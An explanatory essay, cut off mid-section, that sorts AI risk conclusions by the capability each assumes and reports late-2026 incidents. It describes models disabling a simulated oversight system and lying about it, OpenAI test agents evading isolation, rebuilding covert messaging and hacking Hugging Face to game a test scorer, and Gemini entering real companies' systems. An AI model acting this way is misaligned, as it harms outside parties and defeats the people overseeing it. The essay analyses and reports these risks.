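# Which AI risk conclusions need extreme capability and which follow from a limited advantage

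## The conclusions and the question to ask of each

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reach very different conclusions. Some people warn of AI systems that escape their operators for a time and do serious damage, and others warn of human extinction. The arguments also assume very different capabilities, from systems about as able as skilled workers, though faster and far more numerous, to systems that could outmanoeuvre all of humanity. An argument's *capability premise* is what it assumes an AI system, or a group of them, can do. A conclusion that follows from one capability premise may not follow from a weaker one, so the question to ask of each conclusion is how capable the AI has to be for it to hold.

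This became a public dispute in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Others disagreed. Business Today reported that one contributor to MIT Technology Review saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, based on present-day capabilities. Two of that magazine's journalists answered readers' questions in MIT Technology Review's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*. Grace Huckins thought the outcome unlikely, and the other journalist answered no.

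The two sides were largely talking about different AI systems, and they hardly disagreed about present-day ones. Hubinger's post concerned *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported that he later said the risk from models available today is low. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the best-known book predicting extinction, also answer no in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* and say they are worried about AI still to come.

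Some of the disagreement remains after this clarification. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He doubts the step from superintelligence to extinction, and better forecasts of AI progress would not settle that doubt.

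### From loss of control to extinction

Four conclusions recur in these arguments. The weakest is *serious loss of control*, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cause major harm, but people can still regain control. It corresponds closely to what Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call "bounded" loss of control. They classified twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They use "deviation" for events too small to count as national-level emergencies under the United States' risk assessment. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and their example is extinction.

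Many authors use "loss of control" on its own to mean something stronger. Stix and colleagues report that researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 reserved the phrase for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, does not imply that the loss is irreversible, and some definitions include failures that already happen with current systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, for the finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. In July of the same year, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked into another company, Hugging Face, on their own. This does not contradict the finding, because OpenAI lost control of some agents without humanity losing control of AI.

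*Gradual disempowerment* means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any seizure of power. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer that appeared in Hindustan Times, describes a version called "enfeeblement", in which humans cede control until they can no longer define, or even understand, their own destiny. This can happen without any individual system disobeying anyone. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that as AI automates more of society, "we are handing over more and more power to it."

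In a *takeover*, AI systems actively seize power from humanity, whether or not they kill anyone. The Wall Street Journal piece includes speculation that AI systems might keep people as pets, which would be a takeover with survivors. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, also distinguished loss of control from deaths. He expects that building superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanently losing control of it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as saying that "most people could die" in that case, which is weaker than predicting that everyone would.

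*Extinction* means that every human being is dead, so a catastrophe with survivors does not count. Soares insists on this literal sense in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, speaking of "the last human drawing the last breath". Extinction is easily confused with lesser disasters when both are given the same probability. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives a 10% estimate for extinction and another 10% estimate, from more than 270 experts, for "catastrophic harm" within five years if nobody adds safeguards. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is about one in 8,300 of those now alive, and losses of that size could occur without any deaths.

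Two broader labels overlap with these four. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so a takeover that leaves everyone alive but permanently powerless would probably qualify. "P(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of disaster, has no fixed meaning. Axios found that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A p(doom) figure is therefore of little use unless the person giving it says which outcomes it covers.

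The outcomes are ranked by severity, from serious loss of control to extinction. They need not happen in that order, and the capability needed may not rise steadily with severity. A person who used AI to design a virus might cause extinction without any AI system taking power. Gradual disempowerment could be permanent, which would make it worse than a loss of control that people reverse, yet it might happen with AI that could never defeat people in a conflict.

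### No warning, and only one attempt

People attach two further claims, about how events would unfold, to several of the conclusions above. One is that there would be no *warning shot*, a visible and survivable failure that shows the danger before an unrecoverable one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, assumed one was possible when he told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that it might take a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" to make governments act. Soares leans toward expecting no warning, and says that people who let robots build factories and more robots at some point "silently cross the point of no return".

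A slow loss of control does not guarantee a warning shot. The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, expects in its *Q&A* (2026) that loss of control would probably not happen overnight, and borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt "gradually, and then suddenly". But the gradual part might contain no failure dramatic enough for anybody to notice, or people might see the failures and dismiss them.

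The other claim is that there is only one *critical attempt*. The critical attempt is the first time that safety depends on what an AI chooses to do, because the AI could take over if it tried. Before that point, a badly behaved system can do harm, but people survive and correct it. If the first real test ends in a takeover, people can't try again. The two claims are independent. There could be a dozen warning shots and still only one critical attempt, if nothing people learned from weak systems carried over to a strong one. If the first system able to take over tried and happened to fail, there could also be more than one attempt without any warning shot.

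### Necessary and sufficient capability

A capability is *necessary* for a conclusion if the outcome cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if no other ability is needed. To get into a locked house, for example, you have to be able to reach it, but that isn't sufficient because the door is locked. A bulldozer would be sufficient, though not necessary, since a key or an open window would also work. The requirement depends on the house as much as on the visitor, because if the owner leaves the back door open, everyone needs less ability to get in.

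*Extreme capability* means an advantage so large that no human defence or coalition, even with AI help, could reliably stop the system. If such a system tried to take over, it would very likely succeed, almost by definition. Whether takeover requires so large an advantage is a separate question. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an AI need not match or exceed all human capabilities to become very dangerous and only has to "surpass enough of them", as CBS News quotes him. That is a claim about what is necessary, and it doesn't specify which abilities are enough, or for which outcome.

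Confusing the two leads to a different mistake on each side of the debate. Someone alarmed about AI shows that an unstoppable system could kill everyone, then treats the same conclusion as established for systems with a modest advantage. Someone sceptical shows that no unstoppable system is in prospect and concludes that there is nothing to fear, which would follow only if every bad outcome required one. A list in Axios could lead readers to either mistake. It reports that before doomsday became possible, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions from its supervisors, getting into systems that act on the real world, and keeping anyone from switching it off. These are plausible requirements for a system that escapes and stays loose. But a system with all these abilities would still need some means of killing several billion people, and AI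 that contributed to gradual disempowerment might need hardly any of the abilities.

An AI system must also have a reason to use its abilities. A system is *misaligned* if it has goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity intended. It need not be malicious. Soares gives the example of an AI that can achieve its goal, whatever it is, better with more computers, and has no reason to keep the planet habitable for people. So calling a capability "sufficient" for takeover or extinction by AI is short for "sufficient if the system is misaligned and acts on it".

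A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position from which an AI system, or a group of systems, would succeed in disempowering or killing all humans if it tried. A system could hold this advantage and never use it. Whether a system has the advantage depends on its circumstances as well as its ability. AI of ordinary ability might acquire it if people had already put that AI in charge of their armies and factories, and a brilliant system might lack it if confined to an isolated computer.

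### How the capability premise came down

The earliest modern arguments assumed AI vastly superior to people. Arc recounts that Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but later came to believe that a superintelligence without human values would by default kill all humans. His 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* considered AI that might improve itself very quickly and devise its own physical technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the paperclip maximiser famous. In Scientific American's summary, this AI, whose goal is to make paperclips, uses up its raw materials and then moves on to any atoms within reach, including those in people. The details of human defences hardly matter against such a machine, so most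 of the dispute is about whether it will exist and what goals it would have.

From about 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and others argued that AI systems roughly as capable as humans could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. This kind of argument assumes less about the systems' abilities but requires more explanation of the circumstances, such as how many copies would run, what they would control and who would resist. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, and the related literature that followed describe a risk that doesn't depend on AI seizing power at all.

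The older argument is still made alongside the newer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case from superintelligence in 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Wall Street Journal explainer of September 2026 covers all three generations of argument within a few paragraphs, going from a secret bioweapon to the paperclip maximiser to enfeeblement, although these scenarios require very different capabilities from the AI.

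### A check in five steps

An argument about AI risk is easier to judge if one takes its parts in a fixed order.

1. State the conclusion. Who dies, who holds power afterwards, can people recover, and by when is it supposed to happen?
2. State the capability premise: which skills, how many copies, what access to the physical world, and against what defences.
3. Ask whether the premise supports the conclusion. Suppose the AI is misaligned and has exactly these abilities and no others. Does the outcome follow, or does something else have to go wrong too?
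4. Look for a *capability slide*, which means defending an argument's premises with one level of capability and drawing its conclusion from another.
5. Assign probabilities, and do this last.

The exchange in Scripps News about whether engineered plagues could cause extinction is a good test case. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and said he could easily imagine a "much smarter and more strategic" one tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objected that a design is a small part of the work. He said that sequence, temperature and ordering all have to be right, and that laws and supply-chain controls already stop most people from making chemical weapons whose blueprints are public.

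Xing's objection is strong against an AI with a limited advantage. Such a system might contribute to a terrible outbreak, but persuading one person to release a virus is far from killing everybody. Soares answers that he worries about a different sort of AI, one that can "start from almost nothing" and end up with weapons of its own. This meets the objection by assuming extreme capability. He can assume that if he does so consistently, so his evidence that the danger is near must also concern that kind of AI, which rules out the laboratory advice that today's chatbots give. Larsen says openly that he is assuming a more capable AI ("much smarter"), so a reader can see what remains to be shown. Sceptics can also shift between levels of capability, when they start from what present systems cannot do and conclude that no system will do it within ten years.

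The probabilities come last because a single figure such as Hubinger's combines several judgements: that superintelligence arrives within the decade, that it is misaligned, and that everyone dies as a result. A *conditional probability*, the probability of an outcome assuming something else is true, separates these judgements. Two people might agree on how likely extinction is given a misaligned superintelligence and still report very different totals, because one expects such a system by 2030 and the other in the next century. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor, called the published percentages "absolutely unscientific" in the AFP report, and Hinton has described such estimates, his own included, as gut feeling. The separate estimates are still guesses, but they show where people disagree.

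## Stating how capable the AI is assumed to be

Many arguments about AI risk start from the premise that AI will be smarter than humans. This premise is too vague to test. "Humans" might mean an average adult, the best expert in each field, a large company or everyone alive working together. The premise also doesn't specify which tasks count or how much time each side has for them. Bostrom's term "superintelligence" specifies the breadth of the AI's advantage but not its size. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way.

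Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" is easier to work with. Its six entries are amplifying one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could be superb at hacking and mediocre at manipulating people, and a tester could examine each skill separately.

Some people state outright that they are assuming extreme capability. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Cotra expects that if AI goes through a feedback loop of improving itself, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Because the premise is explicit, a reader can see which conclusions it would support. Someone would still have to show that the loop would produce such systems, and that depends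 on which abilities it improves.

### What "smarter" covers

The word "capable" can refer to at least seven quantities, and an AI can be far ahead of people on one of them and behind on another.

*Quality of thought* is how good a system's best ideas are when it has plenty of time, and *speed* is how quickly it reaches them. Speed can't always replace quality, since a weak chess player will probably not find a grandmaster's plan even after thinking for a year. Speed also helps less when the work involves waiting. Suppose a biology project spends half its time on thinking and half on growing cells. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the thinking time to almost nothing, but the cells grow no faster, so the whole project runs slightly less than twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

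The *number of copies* matters because a company can duplicate a trained model but not a trained expert. *Breadth* is the range of the AI's skills. A missing skill can ruin a plan. For example, Eric Xing objects that a virus design is useless to someone who can't do the laboratory work. However, an AI with money might hire a person to do that work.

*Reliability* is how often the system gets something right, and long plans depend on it heavily. If a plan has ten steps that must all work, a system with an 80% chance of success at each step completes the plan about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), while one with a 99% chance completes it about 90% of the time. If the 80% system can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 96% of the time and the whole plan about 66% of the time. The plan's success therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices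 the first failure and responds.

*Coordination* is how well many copies work together. Ten thousand copies that duplicate each other's work, or all make the same mistake, get much less done than ten thousand workers would. *Access* to money, machines and institutions describes the AI's situation more than the AI itself. People can grant access, and an AI might also earn it, steal it or persuade someone to give it.

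A usable capability premise covers how many copies of the system exist, what they do well and badly, how fast and reliable they are, where they run, and what resources they have. For example, a premise might assume a thousand copies running on the developer's own computers with no money. Each copy is as good at finding software flaws as a leading specialist and twenty times as fast. It gets day-long tasks right nine times out of ten but is poor at long-term planning. Readers can disagree with a premise this specific or ask what would follow from it, which they can't really do with "smarter than us".

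### The defenders have AI too

The example is still incomplete because it leaves out the defender. Suppose this system attacks a bank. The bank may be in serious trouble if its staff have only their own skills, but the attacker will have far fewer flaws to exploit if the staff have already run an equally good system on their own software and fixed what it found. The attacker is equally skilled in both cases, and only its advantage over the bank differs.

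Each quantity should be measured against people of the same period, equipped with the AI they will have by then. Someone who compares an AI system of 2030 with the unaided humans of 2020 overstates its advantage. But defensive AI does not necessarily cancel out offensive AI, because defenders may not have the best systems. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic has three internal models that outperform any the public has seen. If one of those turned against people, everyone outside the company would be defending with something weaker. Inside the company, the AI systems guarding against it might be copies of it, with the same goals. Defenders also have to install their repairs, which can take months even when an AI finds the flaw in minutes.

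Defenders start with large advantages in access. People own the computers, can read much of what a system writes, and control the police, the power stations and nearly all the money. An AI with *bounded superiority* has a limited advantage over people in some skills, or in speed, numbers or cost, which resources, defences or other AI systems can offset. No combination of these would reliably offset the advantage of an AI with extreme capability.

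### Omnipotence and sufficiency

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks the case for catastrophe tacitly assumes that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited physical power. He disputes that assumption in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) had already raised the objection and applied it to social institutions too. It also warns that the myth of an omnipotent machine distracts from the immediate risks of particular AI applications and encourages overregulation.

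The objection is right that thinking has limits as a source of power. Benthall gives it a mathematical form, starting from Bostrom's own model of self-improvement. In that model, intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

If the system works on itself, effort O rises with intelligence I, so O = aI + b, where a and b are positive constants and b is the effort of outside researchers. If recalcitrance R is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, which is the "intelligence explosion". Benthall points out that recalcitrance may also rise, because a system makes the easy improvements first. If it rises linearly with intelligence, so that R = cI + d, the growth rate levels off towards a/c and the growth of intelligence approaches a straight line.

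Benthall then asks how a system could predict better, since hacking and manipulation both depend on prediction. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting assumptions by thought alone, because any real reason to change them has to come from evidence. The only remaining way is to get better data, which requires interacting with the world at whatever pace the world allows.

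This is a good argument against a machine that gains supremacy by reasoning alone, but it is weaker against one that can also rent more computers and run experiments. Benthall accepts that the outcome then depends on the environment. Linear growth may also be enough, because a system that improves steadily will eventually pass any fixed level, and will do so soon if a/c is large.

That is also the main reply to Mueller. An AI can be dangerous without unlimited power, as long as it has enough for a particular task against particular opposition. People have cleared rats from hundreds of islands but never from a continent, although the people and the poison are much the same in both places. A continent has more rats, more hiding places and more routes by which new rats arrive. Human power is therefore limited but still enough to wipe out rats on an island, and that success doesn't show that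 people could wipe them out worldwide.

Mueller's objection therefore has a good deal of force against the conclusion that AI could cause extinction, because the task is enormous and a plan that leaves a few thousand survivors has failed. It has very little force against the conclusion that we could seriously lose control of AI, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need to control physical resources to do it.

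### Humans and chimpanzees

A popular argument for extreme capability compares humans with chimpanzees. According to this argument, chimpanzees' survival now depends on human decisions because humans are somewhat more intelligent. AI that surpassed human intelligence by a similar margin would therefore have similar power over humans, through means they could no more foresee than a chimpanzee could foresee a rifle.

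In the book *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman disputes that intelligence alone made humans powerful. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The technologies that made the difference began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, apparently through cultural evolution, as people inherited and added to what earlier generations had learned. The industrial revolution made people far more powerful again, almost certainly without making them innately more intelligent. If he is right, we cannot infer from human history how much power a given amount of extra intelligence brings.

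Chapman probably overstates the early weakness of humans, who had fire and spears and had spread across most of the world long before they farmed. Culture also depends on language and skilled imitation, which are mental abilities, and this is why it accumulated in one species and not the other. So human power may have required both intelligence and thousands of generations of shared learning.

Chapman's objection weakens the inference from one brilliant mind to world domination, but it isn't obviously reassuring. Companies train AI models on an enormous written record of human culture, so a new model starts with much of what took people millennia to collect. Copies can also pass on what they learn faster than people can teach their children. The objection therefore shifts attention to copies, coordination and access, where AI could have large advantages even without being much cleverer than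 people.

The comparison is also weak because chimpanzees did not build humans, could not inspect or switch off the first ones, and had no humans working on their side. People have at least some chance of doing all of these things with AI. One pair of species is very little evidence for a general law, so the argument is best treated as showing that a large gap in power is possible.

### Chess at a handicap

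Chess lets us measure how far superior skill can make up for inferior resources. A stronger player can give *odds* by starting without one of the usual pieces. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that plays far better than any human, and its developers have built versions that give odds.

In November 2025, strong players at a club in Jerusalem played a version of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that started without a rook, the most valuable piece after the queen. The games were slow, with 90 minutes for each player plus 30 seconds per move. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at the speed of fast chess and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. Everyone who beat it at rook odds played with at least 97% accuracy, as judged by another engine.

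Chess ratings make it possible to say how good this is. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The engine scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a lead of about 155 points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so without a rook it played like someone rated 2321, a strong master but well below a grandmaster. It did better against the stronger opponents, and the organisers estimate that a player rated about 2400 would break even. If they are right, a player rated 2800, roughly the level of the best in the world, would be 400 points above the break-even mark and should score about 91%. In slow chess, then, the engine's skill is worth a rook against most masters, and against the very best players it is not.

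The engine's advantage is much larger in fast chess. With about three minutes per player and two seconds added per move, the engine played without one of its rooks against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, lost a match 9.5 to 4.5 with the same rook advantage. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he had expected the extra rook to make more of a difference. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates the gap between the engine's fast and slow results at about 600 rating points, mostly because humans play much worse when they have to hurry.

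The developers later tried a bigger handicap, in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. They offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move, and only Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, won the prize, by 20 to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) predicts that the engine's results would fall noticeably with every extra minute on the clock. Fast games therefore increase the handicap the engine can overcome, but there is still a limit.

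Playing from a losing position is also a separate skill. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that finding the best moves matters much less in these games than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away more pawns. The engine at first used a setting that made it avoid simple, safe positions. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* recounts that it became much stronger after volunteers trained networks for particular handicaps. An AI's strength in a fair contest may therefore be a poor guide to its strength when it has few resources, and specific training could quickly improve the latter.

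These players had no computer help because the rules forbade it. Even a weak player with the same engine and an extra rook should beat Leela easily. Defenders who have good AI they can trust should be compared with that player.

Some of the other differences between chess and a conflict between AI and people make chess easier for the machine, and others make it harder. Both players see the whole board, and the engine can calculate exactly what each move does. It can also practise millions of games against itself at no risk, while nobody can rehearse taking over a society on the real one. An AI would have fewer of these advantages outside chess. But a chess engine can't bribe its opponent, win over the opponent's pieces or make twenty moves before the opponent notices that a game has begun, and an AI in the real world might do something like all three. The match results show that skill can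 make up for a lack of resources, and that how much it can make up for depends heavily on how much time the weaker side has. They don't show how much skill could make up for a lack of military or economic resources.

### AI at the end of 2026

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

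AI has achieved things in mathematics that no person had managed. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. The same newsletter calls AI models remarkably bad at writing.

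METR's tests also show this unevenness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answers, which is possible for code and mathematics but much harder for judgement.

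AI agents do worse on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark trends predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

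Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its human testers are generally skilled programmers, but a specialist who knows the project may finish the same task up to ten times faster. The gap could also close soon, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. However, Naam finds that the figure inside OpenAI has been growing much more slowly. Anyone who uses a time horizon as a capability premise should therefore also give the success rate and the kind of task. Marcus similarly argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success gives no information about dependable performance.

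Low reliability matters little in mathematics, however. A thousand failed attempts at a proof use only computing time, because a proof checker discards the bad ones and a single good one is enough. But if an AI tries to seize power, one visible failure may lead people to shut it down. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's account of how its original tasks differed from real ones. A computer scored all of them, and none required dealing with other autonomous agents, either as partners or rivals. Few punished mistakes or required a model to use scarce resources well. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, but an AI that someone was trying to stop would face most of the difficulties that the original tasks lacked.

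AI in late 2026 has bounded superiority in some fields and is still behind good human experts in others. Its lead is very large in parts of mathematics and smaller in much of programming. None of these results directly measures power over people. Proving the Riemann hypothesis gives an AI no money or factories, and it involves no opponent. Programming skill is more relevant because it carries over to hacking, but how much damage a hacker can do still depends on the defences.

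The strongest link between today's measurements and extreme capability is the use of AI in AI research. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), at least on easily measured tasks. Rodriguez reports their best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version, and Mother Jones quotes Cotra as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence." If the speed-up continues, AI's superiority may not stay bounded for long. But a faster pace at Anthropic is evidence about how soon stronger systems will arrive, not whether they could overpower humanity.

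## When AI systems escape control but can be stopped

Serious loss of control requires the least capability, because the AI doesn't have to be generally better than people. It needs enough autonomy to take many steps without asking anyone, access to something it can damage, some skill at damaging it, and overseers who fail to notice in time. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost the firm about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The program had little or no intelligence, but it could place real orders by itself, and the staff didn't stop it soon enough. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions might still cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment.

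Poor oversight also reduces the skill an AI needs. Suppose each attempt to break into a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. An attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts gets in about 95% of the time (1 − 0.999^3000) if nobody reacts to the failures. If a defender shuts the attacker out after ten attempts, the chance is about 1%.

### What the international report found

In the best-known official assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This is worse than an escape that can be stopped, and they think it would require sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that provides the opportunity.

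Their table of relevant abilities, which they call incomplete, has seven entries:

- acting autonomously towards short-term and long-term goals
- deceiving people
- inferring what people believe and intend
- situational awareness, such as recognising a test
- evading oversight
- persuading people
- replicating and adapting without help

Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level.

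In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of these abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Outside the laboratory, models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. An AI would also have to combine several of these abilities over a long period, which the systems of the time could not do.

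Some of the researchers whom Bengio and colleagues cite think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think AI will never develop the abilities this would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

The February finding is now dated, particularly for long tasks, where METR's measurements have since risen steeply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated the finding in August but cited the February assessment as its source, so it is not independent evidence.

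### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and a research model it did not intend to release. It ran the tests in a closed-off environment and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on July 8 agents began getting around the controls that kept them off the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

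METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). But the agents still went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

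The harm was limited. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, which appeared related to the test. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). But it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

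Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through monitoring that uses a language model to pick out serious security signals. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

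OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious behaviour, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken over the internal service they were using to communicate. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day agents had found a new way to pass messages.

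The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI's intervention. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. Other agents continued inside OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a computing cluster on July 19. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI stopped the tests and had shut down the whole family of research models by July 29.

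METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their test's automatic scorer worked. Some of the test's tasks appear to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, which means hundreds of agents broke into a company to get past a check that did not exist. The agents were very good at hacking, and that was enough to cause the incident even though they judged their own situation poorly.

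### Gemini and the real companies

The Google case required less skill. In May 2026 Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, gave Google's Gemini an exercise in hacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Gemini had internet access by mistake, an error that Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges in several such tests. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model used basic methods to enter three companies' systems. Press accounts describe no damage beyond the unauthorised access.

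Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, and Google confirmed them publicly in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. The model's own behaviour ended the intrusions, since Google did not know about them at the time. A model with the same skill and less restraint would have had about two months before its developer heard of the problem.

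Other companies found similar cases when they looked for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three that the company found by reviewing records of its past tests.

### Rogue agents or careless operators

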